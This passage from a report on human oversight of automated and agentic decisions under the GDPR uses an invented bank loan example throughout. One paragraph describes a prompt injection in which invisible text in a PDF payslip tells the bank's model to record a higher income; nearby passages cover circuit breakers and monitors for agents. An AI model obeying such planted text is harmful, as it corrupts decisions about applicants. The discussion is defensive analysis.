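The AEPD also sets out when an agent should stop for human approval. The agent should stop before high-impact actions, such as editing sensitive data or making a final decision in health care, and before irreversible ones, such as deleting data permanently, making payments or sending messages. It should also stop when it behaves unusually, for instance by opening a database unrelated to its task. Users may add their own limits, such as requiring approval for purchases above a certain amount.

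Applied to the invented loan agent, these criteria might lead to the following approval points.

| Action | Can the bank undo it? | Possible approval point |
|---|---|---|
| Enter income from the payslip | Yes, if it keeps the earlier value | When the payslip and the application disagree |
| Request a credit report | No, the agency already has the request | Before the request, if the applicant hasn't been told about it |
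| Write a draft refusal | Yes, nothing has left the bank | None, because the next step has one |
| Send the refusal | No, it can only send a correction | Before sending |
| Report the refusal to other organisations | Partly, but they may already have acted on it | Before reporting |
| Delete the applicant's documents | Only from a backup | Before deletion |

Adding approval points does not always give people more control. If the agent handled 300 applications a day and asked for approval at all six steps, officers would face 1,800 requests a day and would probably start approving them without checking. The bank can reduce the number of requests by making more actions reversible. If the software keeps deleted documents for two months, a mistaken deletion does little harm, so deletions need no approval. The AEPD recommends planning for reversibility from the design stage and adjusting an agent's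 autonomy to the risk of each use.

At each approval point, the officer should see the sources as well as the agent's summary, because the summary may leave out a fact that would have changed the officer's mind.

A loan applicant could add invisible text to a PDF payslip that instructs the bank's model to record a higher income. The AEPD describes a security principle for such cases, the "rule of 2", under which an agent should not simultaneously process unchecked material, have access to sensitive information and act automatically. The loan agent does all three, so the bank must have a person approve its actions, secure the material it reads, or cut off its access to sensitive data. The AEPD treats the rule as a minimum for security, and meeting it doesn't ensure that the processing is lawful or the data are accurate.

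Agents also work too fast for a person to watch every step. The AEPD recommends automatic "circuit breakers" that stop an agent when it gets stuck in a loop, drifts from its goal or opens large numbers of records. Other software can monitor the agent and hand control to a person when something looks wrong. These measures work only for anomalies that somebody has anticipated, so an agent that misreads one payslip but otherwise behaves normally would not trigger them.

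Article 22 applies to agents as it does to other systems. The AEPD notes that many uses fall outside it, such as an agent that sends employees news summaries based on their declared interests. If an agent makes significant decisions about people, the controller must rely on an exception and provide the usual safeguards. The AEPD also warns organisations against shifting all responsibility to the person supervising the agent when the fault lies in how the organisation designed the processing.

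Other authorities that have addressed agents include the EDPS, which published a report in November 2025, and Turkey's data protection authority, the KVKK, which issued guidance on 12 March 2026, according to Egemenoglu's *Approaches of Turkish and International Authorities to Agentic AI*. The Turkish guidance gives companies a reason to review their logging, access controls and human oversight, according to a commentary on Mondaq.

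In January 2026, the ICO published a report with four scenarios for how AI agents might develop over the next two to five years. It stressed that organisations remain responsible for the agents they use. According to Data Protection Report's *Agentic AI* (2026), the ICO also expected that agents could increase the number of automated decisions and that organisations might define an agent's purposes too broadly. For example, a bank that tells its agent to "manage customer relationships" gives its officers no clear basis for deciding which actions are out of bounds.

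The ICO also sees an opportunity in agents, which could help people exercise their rights or do it for them. A refused applicant's own agent might detect the wrong income, attach her new contract and request a review within minutes. This could help people who would never have complained themselves, including some of those affected by the 160 unseen errors. It could also bring a bank thousands of requests a month, and each would still need a person with time to read it.

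## Which working arrangements let a person intervene?

A reviewer needs time, and only the organisation can provide it. In the invented loan example, the bank's software sends 2,000 doubtful applications a month to loan officers. If each application takes 12 minutes, the reviews take 400 hours a month. An officer has perhaps 120 productive hours a month after meetings, leave and training, so the bank needs four officers.

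### Two reviewers instead of four

Suppose two of the four officers leave and the bank, to save money, doesn't replace them.

| Officers | Hours available | Minutes per case if they open all 2,000 | Cases left over each month if they take 12 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 480 | 12, with 80 hours to spare | 0 |
| 3 | 360 | 10.8 | 200 |
| 2 | 240 | 7.2 | 800 |

An officer with less time for each case has to shorten or drop particular tasks. Suppose he spends five of the 12 minutes comparing documents with the recorded data, four deciding and writing down his reasons, and an average of three on the phone, because he calls one applicant in four and each call takes 12 minutes. To get down to 7.2 minutes, he could stop phoning applicants, including those like the woman who changed jobs, but he would still have to save almost two minutes on comparing documents or on deciding and writing his reasons.

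If loan officers no longer consider the relevant data, the refusals they confirm may be solely automated decisions in law. This can happen without any change to the software. It still holds each refusal, the override still works, and the DPIA still describes a loan officer who reviews every doubtful case. An authority that inspected only the screens would miss the problem, but it could find out by asking for the number of cases, the number of reviewers and their hours.

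The bank could let the officers keep their 12 minutes, but then 800 more applicants would join the queue each month, and managers would soon want to release files unread. A more honest option would be to send the officers only 1,200 files and treat the other 800 decisions as solely automated, so that Article 22 and its safeguards apply to them.

Robodebt, an Australian scheme that ran from 2016 to 2019, provides field evidence that pressure for volume can weaken human review. Its software compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and issued debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but according to the EDPS, many processed them without proper review, partly because internal targets rewarded the number of notices over their accuracy. The scheme had other faults, so nobody can say how many wrong notices more time would have prevented. The EDPS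 also cites a 2017 paper in which Cummings found that time pressure can worsen automation bias, but the paper concerned aviation, where decisions take seconds.

A bank that times its officers only on simple files will set the quota too high for the difficult ones. In the EDPS's example, confirming that a photo shows a person driving may take less time than judging whether it shows an offence.

### Authority without fear of reprisal

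Written authority helps the reviewer who suspects an error but doesn't know whether he may act on it. The bank's rules might let any officer overturn a refusal on a loan of up to €20,000 without asking a superior. Written authority should also let officers pause automated refusals when an error recurs, until somebody has looked for the cause. If an officer finds three files in one morning in which the software has treated two weeks' pay as a month's, overturning those three refusals doesn't help the applicants whose files he never sees.

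The EDPS calls this "stop-the-line" authority, a term from factories where any worker may halt the assembly line. Borrowing the idea is sensible, but the EDPS cites no trial of it among people who review decisions. A pause in lending also delays loans to good applicants. The bank could limit the delay by having a manager decide the same day whether to resume.

Formal authority to overrule an algorithm is of little use if people risk punishment for using it. In Poland, a trainer warned employment clerks that the ministry would check any profile they changed, and they changed very few. The AP wants assessors to be free to go against the algorithm without being punished for a mistake, though it thinks wrong decisions should still have some consequences. A bank can meet both aims by judging a loan officer on whether he read the file and gave sensible reasons, not on whether the borrower later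 defaulted.

Monitoring can have the same effect as a threat. The AP warns that it may make assessors less willing to question an algorithm openly. But the bank needs a log of overrides to know whether review works. If managers examine only the overrides, officers will learn that confirming a refusal is safer. Managers should check confirmed refusals too, and tell officers in advance how they will use the results.

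At least one court has given working arrangements legal weight. *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by the law firm Shoosmiths for London's councils, lists the controls that led an Austrian court not to find that processing was solely automated. The organisation trained its advisers to assess cases independently, had people routinely scrutinise the results, kept records and discussed outcomes with those concerned. There was also a right to independent review, and somebody moderated the decisions. The September 2025 ruling appears to continue the dispute over Austria's employment service. A bank could use this list to decide what to set up, but its advisers might still follow the score with every control in place.

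### Training on known failures

An officer who has only seen the system work correctly won't know what its mistakes look like. The EDPS therefore wants training to include real cases in which the system was wrong, with instructions on how to respond. For the loan officers, these cases could be the misread first payslip, the misplaced comma and the empty address field.

Exposing people to failures during training is one of the few arrangements with direct experimental support. The EDPS cites research in which it reduced automation bias among people supervising an industrial process, though the result may not carry over fully to loan files. General training looks weaker, since flawed advice still misled the trained doctors in the Pakistani trial.

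The AP's suggestions for training would also work well as a test for assessors. Assessors should know which inputs matter most, how changing those inputs affects the result, how often the algorithm errs and which groups it flags more often. They should also be able to justify accepting a result as well as rejecting it. The AP also says that trainers should not present the algorithm as infallible or encourage assessors to adjust decisions to suit the organisation, for example to retain customers.

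Overseers' training can go out of date when the vendor replaces the model, because old failures may disappear and new ones may appear. The EDPS checklist therefore includes reviewing the oversight procedure after every update. A bank could make that review a condition for installing an update.

Recording that training took place is much easier than knowing whether it worked. In a podcast from the Oxford Internet Institute (2026), the legal scholar Johann Laux imagined giving a new overseer two sheets of paper explaining that bias and errors are bad. The organisation could then record that it had instructed her, but to learn whether she followed the instructions it would have to test her, which Laux conceded is slow and costly. He also said that the international standards body ISO was still far from finishing a standard on human oversight, so a bank had no agreed benchmark from ISO at the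 time.

Training is also limited because awareness of a bias doesn't remove its causes. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act concentrates on providers and so doesn't deal adequately with design and context as causes of the bias. In the loan example, a vendor can warn the officers about automation bias on every screen, but the bank decides how many officers it employs.

### Subject expertise

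A loan officer needs to understand lending, not only the software. An officer who understands credit scores may still not know that a signed contract for a permanent job is better evidence of future income than two weeks of pay. The AP suggests asking whether assessors could make the decision without the algorithm. If they couldn't, they have little basis for disagreeing with it.

In the Basque Country, police and later judges had the reverse problem with a tool that estimates the risk of severe violence by a partner. They knew their fields, but the EDPS reports that they often had too little training to interpret the scores, and that some followed the recommendations uncritically. Wrong suggestions misled even very experienced radiologists, though less than they misled inexperienced ones. A bank therefore has reason to give its hardest files to experienced officers.

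Expertise also fades with disuse. The EDPS points to Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot switched off. The pilots had too little training in flying the aircraft by hand in that situation and failed to recover from a stall. All 228 people on board died. To keep its officers in practice, the bank can have them decide some applications without any score. The comparison with flying is loose, because an officer can stop and ask a colleague. But deciding a few files a week unaided takes little time and shows the bank whether its officers can still assess applications themselves.

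### Breaks, rotation and a say in the design

Breaks and rotation are meant to counter fatigue and habit. An officer might spend the morning on deferred loans and the afternoon on customers' requests for review, which would also show him how his colleagues' mistakes affect people. The monitoring research that Bainbridge cited supports breaks, though reading loan files is more varied than watching a display. The EDPS offers no experiment on rotating reviewers. Rotation can also do harm, because an officer who moves on every month may leave just as he begins to recognise the model's typical errors.

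Some assessors need more support than breaks. The EDPS describes content moderators at subcontractors of large technology companies who judge violent or abusive material within seconds, often without counselling. It regards stable contracts, fair pay and healthy hours as conditions for effective oversight. The AP would add a confidential adviser and colleagues whom an assessor can ask for help. A loan officer sees less distressing material, but a benefits officer may need the same support because their decisions can leave a family without income.

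Reviewers should also help design the process, because they work more closely with the cases than managers and developers do. The AP suggests that they advise on which factors to leave to the algorithm and which to a person. During a trial before launch, they can report how long a review takes, what knowledge they lack and which variables the model is missing. An afternoon with the loan officers might have revealed that the screen shows monthly income but not how many weeks it covers. The AP gives no evidence that involving reviewers improves decisions, and officers may favour a design that makes their own work easier. But the bank has to run a trial anyway to set a realistic workload, so it can ask the officers then.

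### One reviewer, two, or a team

If one officer misses an error, a second might catch it. The AI Act applies this idea to remote biometric identification, such as live facial recognition. As Shoosmiths explains, two competent people must check a match independently before anyone acts on it. The EDPS recommends that more than one person independently review decisions with legal effects or a high impact, such as those in disciplinary proceedings.

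Two officers can work in sequence or in parallel. In sequence, the second officer sees the first's decision and confirms or challenges it. The EDPS considers this suitable where there is time for reflection. But the first officer's decision can anchor the second, as the score can, and each may be less careful because the other is there. In parallel, neither knows the other's answer, which protects their independence but means doing all the work twice.

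Parallel review helps less than one might expect. In the invented example, the 2,000 files contained 240 errors. Single reviewers corrected 120 of them but also reversed 35 sound outputs. If two officers read every file independently, each performs as well as before, and their mistakes are unrelated, they will both catch 60 of the errors and both miss 60, and only one of them will catch each of the other 120. They will also disagree about roughly 69 sound outputs. The outcome then depends on who settles the 189 disagreements.

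| Arrangement | Errors corrected | Sound outputs reversed | Wrong decisions left | Hours a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 120 | 35 | 155 | 400 |
| Two in parallel, with a third of equal skill who takes 12 minutes | 120 | 2 | 122 | 838 |
| Two in parallel, with an expert who takes 30 minutes and settles 80% of disputes correctly | 156 | 14 | 98 | 895 |

An equally skilled third officer catches only half of the disputed errors, which brings the total back to 120. The bank has doubled its costs and mainly prevented wrong reversals. The expert does better because she has more time and knows that the case is disputed. Even these figures are optimistic, because real officers share the same training, screen and documents. If the new job isn't in the file, a second officer is as likely to miss it as the first.

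There is little experimental evidence that a second reviewer helps. The EDPS cites a laboratory study by Schikora, but it was about bribery, and adding a second decision-maker made corrupt choices more common. The tiebreaker that helped in *Beyond AI advice* settled disagreements between a person and an AI, not between two people.

A team that combines different kinds of knowledge may make better use of staff time. The AP describes a "team-in-the-loop", in which people intervene at several points. At the bank, a clerk could check before scoring that the recorded income covers a full month. An officer would then judge the application, and an analyst who knows the model would answer his questions and look for patterns in his overrides. The clerk would have caught the applicant's problem before a score could influence the officer. The analyst doesn't need to read every file, so the arrangement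 might take 30 extra hours a month instead of 400. However, the officer may assume the analyst has checked the model, while the analyst assumes the officer would notice if it went wrong. Putting each person's tasks in writing reduces that risk. The AP cites no trial that compares a team with a single reviewer.

### Settling disagreements

The EDPS checklist includes a documented tie-breaking process for disputes between reviewers. The bank could send the file to an experienced colleague who sees both sets of reasons but not the names or the score. The bank would not send a refusal until the colleague had decided, and the colleague would have two working days to do so because waiting also harms the applicant.

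Some disputes are about policy rather than a single file, and management has to set that policy. If one officer counts a signed employment contract as income and another doesn't, the tiebreaker can settle that case, but the same dispute will recur. One respondent to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens consultation also recommended writing down the steps an assessor can take if they doubt the algorithm itself, since a colleague's second opinion on one loan won't fix a faulty model.

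The EDPS wants organisations to record how often reviewers agree. A low rate suggests that the policy is unclear. A rate near 100% may mean that the cases are easy or that the second reviewer copies the first. The organisation can tell which by hiding the first reviewer's decisions from the second for a month and seeing whether the rate falls.

### Who answers for a mistake

When a wrong refusal comes to light, the officer who confirmed it is the easiest person to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame and protect the technology, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona while the safety driver was watching a television show on her phone. American investigators found that her distraction kept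 her from acting in time. They also noted that Uber's design did too little to ensure she was supervising the car.

Root-cause analysis examines more than the actions of the last person involved. Suppose an officer confirmed the refusal of the applicant with the new job. The analysis might find that he had seven minutes for the file because the bank had cut two posts, that the screen didn't show what period the income covered, and that the bank had no rule for deferring files with less than a month's pay. Someone other than the officer needs to fix each of these problems, and the bank can use the case in its next training course.

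Root-cause analysis comes from aviation and other safety-critical work. It succeeds in aviation partly because crashes are obvious and independent investigators examine them. A bank lacks these conditions, since a wrongly refused borrower usually goes away without complaining, and if she does complain, the bank investigates itself. The analysis is therefore limited by how many of its errors the bank knows about.

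The AP wants controllers to track complaints, objections and requests for human intervention, and to follow them up. The bank could record the cause of each successful request and require the model's owner to examine any cause that appears in five cases in a month. Reviewers also notice patterns, such as the system flagging people with a certain level of education unusually often. The AP wants the organisation to act on these reports without making reviewers responsible for overseeing the whole process.

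Someone senior has to receive all this. Respondents to the Dutch consultation proposed that larger organisations name a high-level person responsible for algorithmic decisions and train managers as well as assessors. They also warned of "policy washing", in which an organisation builds a political choice into technology and nobody later answers for it. Banks have a head start because they already have controls on statistical models. Ali Shah of the consultancy Accenture, who once worked at the ICO, said in the Oxford Internet Institute podcast that banks are adapting these controls to AI. Under these "three lines of defence", the business unit manages its own risks, a separate risk department checks it, and internal auditors check both.

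Shoosmiths concludes from the GDPR's general duties that organisations probably have an active duty to train reviewers and assess the quality of their work. A flawed review might technically satisfy Article 22 but still breach the duty of accountability.

### Laux's institutionalised distrust

Laux pointed out in the podcast that people trust an AI system more when they hear that a human is involved. If the human is ineffective, that trust is misplaced. In 2023 he proposed designing oversight around distrust, on the assumption that overseers may be incompetent or have poor incentives. He took the idea from the sociologist Piotr Sztompka, who argued that democracies earn trust by building distrust into their institutions, such as elections and courts. The EDPS summarises Laux's six principles, which the table applies to the bank.

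| Principle | What it requires | At the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Justification | A detailed report on why the system is necessary, its goals and the expected results | The bank explains why it needs automated scoring and what the officers add |
| Periodic mandates | Term limits or rotation for those in supervisory roles, such as auditors | A new auditor every few years, before the old one grows too close to management |
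| Collective decisions | Several people or bodies share the supervision | Two officers for the largest loans |
| Limited institutional competence | Narrow mandates, so that no body monopolises decisions | The team that built the model doesn't also judge complaints about it |
| Justiciability and accountability | People can challenge the institution in court | A refused applicant can sue, and the records are available |
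| Transparency | Disclosure of how oversight works, whether it is genuine, whether it uses AI itself, and how it performed in tests | The bank publishes how often its officers correct wrong scores |

The principles would address problems that better training would not solve. A loan officer with a quota has a reason to confirm refusals even if he understands the model well, and publishing his team's results would expose that. But the principles also conflict with each other. An auditor who has to leave after three years takes her knowledge of the system with her, and a group may be no more competent than its members.

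Laux's principles rest on democratic theory, not on trials with reviewers. The EDPS adds that institutionalised distrust may fail where an organisation's norms are biased, since a second officer who shares the bank's prejudice will approve what the first one did. This is a serious concern because professionals interviewed for the Joint Research Centre's study put their employer's interests first. Laux describes the principles as a general scaffolding for local arrangements and says they would not make AI systems free of risk.

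### How much is worthwhile for low-risk decisions?

If an hour of an officer's time costs the bank €40, reviewing 2,000 deferred loans costs €16,000 a month. In the invented example, this review results in 85 fewer wrong decisions. Avoiding each one costs about €190, which is modest compared with a €10,000 loan.

Suppose the same officers review 2,000 requests to raise an overdraft limit by €100, and the software gets 4% of them wrong. If the officers again catch half of the errors and reverse 2% of the correct outputs, they correct 40 decisions and wrongly reverse about 38. The bank pays €16,000 for about two more correct decisions. It would do better to let customers ask for a review and have officers check a sample of 100 decisions for €800. The EDPS accepts lighter oversight for lower-risk processing, but warns that sampling finds errors only after the decision has taken effect. It suggests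 checking more cases where the risk is higher or the system is less confident.

The simplest arrangements are worth having everywhere. An organisation can easily put in writing that an officer may override the system, promise that he won't suffer for it, and name the person he should call when something looks wrong. Double review and expert tiebreakers take more work and are better suited to decisions that can take away someone's home, job or income.

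A bank can also be wrong about which decisions are low-risk. For most customers, €100 of overdraft is a convenience, but someone whose rent is due tomorrow may need it to make the payment. The bank could ask on the request form whether the money is urgent and send urgent requests to an officer the same day.

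## How can human intervention be tested?

The invented bank knows that its officers prevent 85 wrong decisions a month only because the example supplies the right answer for every file. A real bank would see that its officers had confirmed 1,845 of the 2,000 doubtful outputs and overridden 155. It would not know which overrides were right or how many of the confirmed outputs were wrong.

The bank can read override rates and review times from its software. To find out whether the officers were right, it needs the correct answer for at least some files. It can plant files with known errors, or have someone re-examine real files.

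### What an override rate leaves out

The officers overrode 155 of 2,000 outputs, an override rate of 7.75%. They corrected an error in 120 of those cases and reversed a sound output in 35. If they had instead reversed 155 outputs chosen at random, they would have corrected about 19 errors and reversed about 136 sound outputs, since 12% of the outputs are wrong.

| | Override rate | Errors corrected | Sound outputs reversed | Wrong decisions left |
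|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0% | 0 | 0 | 240 |
| The bank's officers | 7.75% | 120 | 35 | 155 |
| Random overrides | 7.75% | about 19 | about 136 | about 357 |

Random overriding leaves more wrong decisions than no review at all, but an authority that saw only the override rate could not distinguish it from the officers' genuine review. The rate is still worth recording, because if it stays at zero over thousands of files, or halves after the bank cuts two posts, somebody should find out why. The AP treats the rate as a starting point for further investigation. It is a poor target, because officers can reach any rate by reversing files they haven't read.

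Two other figures are much more informative. The officers catch 50% of the errors (120 of 240) and wrongly reverse about 2% of the sound outputs (35 of 1,760). An authority needs both figures, since an officer who overrode everything would catch every error but also reverse every sound output.

At these rates, human review reduces the number of wrong decisions only if the system errs in more than about 3.8% of the files. Below that, wrong reversals outnumber corrections. This calculation treats a wrongful refusal and a wrongly granted loan as equally bad, though a refused applicant might consider the refusal worse.

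### The 95% figure from Spain

Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a man will attack a woman again after she has reported him for abuse. An officer fills in a questionnaire, then the software adds up the weighted answers and assigns a risk level. At low levels the woman mainly gets follow-up calls, while at the extreme level she may get 24-hour protection, according to The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024).

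The EDPS reports that an external audit found police following VioGén's recommendations in 95% of cases. The audit is *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) by Eticas, a Spanish organisation that examines algorithms. Eticas took the figure from a 2014 work by Jorge Zurita Bayona and did not measure it independently. The BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed* also attributes the figure to a 2014 study. The figure is therefore older than the 2019 questionnaire that police were using at the time of the audit. Eticas asked the Interior Ministry for the system's data but never received it.

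Eticas concluded that VioGén is in practice an automated system with minimal human oversight. That may be true, but the rate at which officers agree with the software can't establish it. If the software assesses 100 women and sets the risk too low for five, officers who raise the level for exactly those five agree with it 95% of the time and catch every error. If it sets the risk too low for 20 and officers raise the level for five of the 100 at random, they still agree 95% of the time but catch only about one of the 20 errors.

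The 95% figure is even harder to interpret because officers can raise a risk level but not lower it. An officer who thinks a level is too high cannot change it, and the statistics count this as agreement. If the same rule applied in 2014, the 95% includes an unknown number of disagreements.

Later attacks don't settle the question either. In 2022, police in Madrid accepted a low-risk score for Lobna Hemid, and her husband killed her seven weeks later, according to a newspaper investigation in the AI Incident Database. Her death shows how much harm a wrong score can do, but not how often officers accept one. Eticas studied court records on 126 women who had reported abuse and were later killed by partners or former partners. It counted the 71 who had no protection order as cases that VioGén had missed, but acknowledged that the records also reflected judges' decisions.

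Most women killed after reporting abuse had low risk levels, but so do most women in the system. Martínez Garay, García Ortiz and colleagues show that the share of cases that ended in murder rose with the risk level, from 0.01% at the lowest to 0.32% at the highest level for which they give a figure. The software therefore does distinguish between levels of risk.

Police protection can also make it hard to tell whether an override was right. Suppose an officer raises a woman's risk level and the police protect her. If nobody attacks her, the records can't show whether she would have been safe without protection. Banks have a similar problem with refused applicants, who never get the chance to repay.

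Spain has since introduced a new version, VioGén-2, under the Ministerio del Interior's *Instrucción 1/2025, de la Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad* (2025), which took effect on 30 June 2025. The officer makes the final decision in every case. But he can still only raise the risk level, and he sees the software's classification first, which could anchor his judgment. The ministry also made a change that doesn't depend on an officer noticing that a score is wrong. It abolished the lowest level, "no appreciable risk", because some women at that level were later attacked, a few of them seriously.

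By January 2025, police had carried out more than 7.1 million VioGén assessments. The ministry could use these records to publish how often officers raise a risk level, but the latest public figure appears to be from 2014. Martínez Garay and colleagues write that the lack of data makes it harder for outside researchers to detect problems or propose improvements.

### Time, agreement and complaints

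A review time of ten seconds can show that an officer did not read a long file. A long review time is weaker evidence that he did read it, because he may have left the file open while doing something else. Averages can also hide very short reviews. An average of 12 minutes could mean 12 minutes for every file, or one minute for half of them and 23 for the rest.

When overrides are rare, reviewers can agree on most files even if they lack skill. Two officers who each override 7.75% of files at random will agree on about 86%, because both usually confirm. If two officers have the skill assumed in the example and their mistakes are unrelated, they agree on about 91%. A bank that reports 90% agreement has therefore given very little evidence that its officers review files well.

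Statisticians correct for chance agreement with a measure called Cohen's kappa. It is 0 when two people agree only as often as they would by chance, and 1 when they always agree. For the two skilled officers it is about 0.34. Even a kappa of 1 shows only that reviewers are consistent, not that they are right, because two officers could both overlook the applicant's new job.

Complaints can reveal facts that aren't in any log. If 30 refused applicants complain and the bank finds that 15 are right, it can look for the causes of those 15 wrong decisions. It can't conclude that half of its refusals are wrong, because people with a strong case are more likely to complain. A low number of complaints may also mean that applicants can't find the form.

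Some groups complain less than others, which can make a system look better than it is. The Spanish authorities explained VioGén's lower scores for women born abroad by noting that these women report new attacks less often after their first report. Martínez Garay and colleagues asked whether the women suffered fewer attacks or went back to the police less often. They found that between 2015 and 2021, relative to population, partners or former partners killed about five times as many foreign-born women as Spanish-born women after an earlier report. A bank should likewise find out whether some groups rarely complain before it takes a lack of complaints from them as a sign that its system works well.

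### Seeded cases

A seeded case is a file with a known error that the bank places among real files to see whether officers notice it. The AP calls this "mystery shopping" and suggests doing it repeatedly. The EDPS checklist also recommends planting errors regularly and recording how accurately and quickly operators respond.

The bank could copy an old file, change the identifying details and record two weeks' pay as a full month's income. Another file might contain a misplaced comma or someone else's repayment history. The software must keep the result from reaching a real person or a credit agency. Since officers phone one applicant in four, someone at the bank has to answer calls to the invented applicant. Officers should know that the bank uses seeded cases, but not which files are seeded.

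Suppose the bank seeds 50 errors in a month and the officers catch 25. The best estimate is that they catch half of such errors, but the true rate could be higher or lower because the test is small. The 95% interval, the usual way to express that uncertainty, runs from about 36% to 64%. If the officers caught half of 200 seeded errors, the interval would narrow to about 43% to 57%, but the test would take 40 hours of their time instead of ten.

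The result for a single officer is much less certain. If he catches six of 12 seeded errors, the interval runs from about 25% to 75%.

The bank also has to seed files in which the system's output is sound, or an officer could pass the test by overriding everything. But wrong overrides are rare, so measuring their rate takes many files. If officers override two of 100 seeded sound files, the confidence interval for that rate runs from about 0.6% to 7%, or about 10 to 123 of the 1,760 sound outputs in a month. Having an expert re-examine all 155 real overrides would be more informative and would take 31 hours at 12 minutes each.

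Seeded cases test only for errors that somebody has thought of. Nobody would have seeded a misread first payslip from a new job until the bank learned that its software makes that error. Planted errors may also be easier to spot than real ones, which would make officers look better at catching errors than they are. The bank can reduce both problems by taking its seeded errors from successful complaints.

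### Threat Image Projection in airports

Airport security has an established version of this test, called Threat Image Projection (TIP). While screeners check X-ray images of bags, the software shows them realistic but fictional threats, such as weapons, at unpredictable moments. Screeners then see immediately whether they found the threat. The EDPS recommends TIP as a model for other kinds of oversight because it keeps people attentive when real threats are rare and lets them learn from their mistakes.

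However, the EDPS gives no figures on how well TIP works. Airports' use of TIP shows that an organisation can test people during their normal work, but not that this helps them find more real threats. Screeners' scores on the fictional threats would not prove this either, since screeners may learn to recognise the images. A stronger test would be to send dummy weapons through checkpoints with and without TIP and compare how many the screeners find.

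TIP also suits X-ray screening better than lending. Whether a bag contains a gun is a matter of fact, but two competent loan officers may disagree about whether a new job makes up for old debts. Instant feedback therefore works better for clear errors, such as a wrong income figure, than for matters of judgement.

Seeding also makes errors more frequent. If an officer meets a real error about once a week and the bank adds one seeded error a day, he meets six times as many errors as before. This may keep him alert, but the test then measures how he works when errors are fairly frequent, and he may do worse if the seeding stops.

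### Files without a score and files the system did not select

Seeded cases measure how many errors officers catch, but not how much the score influences their decisions. To measure that influence, the bank can have officers decide some files without the system, as both the AP and the EDPS suggest. For example, it could take 200 files and hide the score in a random half. If officers refuse 40 of the 100 applicants whose scores are hidden and 60 of the 100 whose scores are shown, the score has probably led to more refusals. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 6 to 34 percentage points.

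This doesn't show which refusals were right, so the bank would need experts to examine the files. The bank can also give officers copies of the same file with different scores. If most officers approve the applicant when they see 640 and refuse her when they see 540, the score largely determines the decision. An authority could use such a result to argue that the bank "draws strongly" on the score, which is the test in the SCHUFA ruling.

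The bank could also mix in random files from the 8,000 that the model would normally decide alone. The model gets 2% of these wrong, so a sample of 200 would contain about four errors. These are too few to judge the officers by, but they can reveal a type of error that the deferral rule misses.

Mixing in random files is more useful when a file's selection suggests that something is wrong with it. Suppose tax officials correct 30% of the returns that software has flagged. If they also correct 28% of random returns in the same queue, without knowing which are which, either the software selects poorly or the officials find fault with whatever they receive. The drawback is that some people undergo a check they would otherwise have avoided, so the random group should be small.

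### Sampling the decision logs

In a log sample, an auditor reads past decisions and judges whether they were right. The EDPS checklist says the sample should contain different outcomes, such as approvals and refusals.

If the bank sampled its 2,000 reviewed files at the checklist's example rate of 10%, it would get about 15 overrides and 185 confirmed outputs. The confirmed outputs matter most, because they are where the missed errors are, 120 of them across all the files. An expert who read all 185 and made no mistakes would find about 12 errors. The bank could then estimate that its officers had missed between 70 and 200 errors across the 2,000 files, and had therefore caught between 37% and 63% of all errors.

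This estimate is about as precise as the one from 50 seeded errors, but takes 37 hours instead of ten. However, the errors are real and may include types nobody would have thought to seed. The expert can read only what is in the file, so she too would miss a new job that the applicant never had the chance to mention.

Sampling can catch a wrong decision only after the person has received it, and most wrong decisions fall outside the sample. Of the bank's 10,000 decisions a month, 315 are still wrong after review. A 10% sample would contain about 32 of these and leave about 283 unread. Sampling also does not count as review of the decisions outside the sample, which remain solely automated unless someone has meaningfully reviewed them.

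The EDPS also warns that a sample can miss errors that affect particular groups. If 50 of the 10,000 applicants have a protected address, a random 10% sample will include only about five of them. The bank could instead read all 50 files.

### When monitoring makes reviewers afraid

The Polish employment clerks, who expected to have to justify any change, rarely changed a profile. Counting overrides can therefore reduce them, and the lower count then looks like evidence that the system is accurate.

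The bank can check confirmed outputs as well as overrides, report results from seeded errors for the whole team, and use individual results for training. Twelve seeded errors are too few to judge one officer, so someone who catches six may be much better or much worse than his colleagues. One month's results can't justify a penalty, but the bank has to act if someone misses most errors month after month.

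Tests can also help show whether officers fail to notice errors or notice them and say nothing. If officers catch 80% of the errors in a training session where nothing depends on the result, but only 50% of similar errors in their normal work, they evidently have the skill to find more. The bank should then look at their workload and ask them anonymously whether they fear the consequences of overriding the system.

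### What an authority could ask for as proof

An authority could ask the bank for four kinds of evidence that human intervention works.

| Evidence | What the bank would provide | What authorities have said so far |
|---|---|---|
| A test before launch | The share of errors caught and of sound outputs reversed | The AP advises a test with reviewers |
| Results in the DPIA | The method, the results and any changes made afterwards | The AP says that the DPIA can include them |
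| A new test after each update | The same figures for the new version | The EDPS checklist includes re-evaluating the oversight procedure |
| An outside audit | An independent report on the system and its reviewers | The EDPS recommends regular external audits |

No data protection authority appears to require any of the four from controllers in general. The GDPR requires a DPIA for processing like the bank's, and the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024) considers that the DPIA must cover compliance with Article 22. But a bank could meet that requirement by describing its officers' tasks, without measuring how well they perform them. Levitina proposes that the DPIA include a review of the human reviewers' performance.

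The AP has come closest to demanding proof by asking the Dutch tax authority to test every selection tool. But its condition on meaningful human intervention doesn't specify how many wrong selections officials must catch. In Italy, the order against Foodinho required regular checks of the algorithms' accuracy, which is different from testing the people who review the results.

A test before launch is useful only if it reflects normal working conditions. Four officers with 12 minutes per file might pass a test that two officers with seven minutes per file might fail. An authority should ask for a new test after staff cuts, a higher quota or a software update, which can make an old result worthless even if the new model is more accurate overall.

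Outside auditors need access to the logs. Eticas had no access to VioGén's data, so it had to rely on court records and on interviews with women and their lawyers. It also found that most studies of the system came from people who had helped develop it or had ties to the ministry or the police. A data protection authority, by contrast, can demand records and carry out its own audit. It could also bring its own seeded cases, so that the bank can't choose easy ones.

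None of the authorities' documents sets a pass mark and, as with review times, no single figure would suit every system. An authority could at least ask the bank to show that its officers leave fewer wrong decisions than the model would alone. In the example, the officers leave 155 wrong decisions, while the model alone would leave 240. The bank would then have to explain why catching half of the model's errors is good enough for a €10,000 loan.
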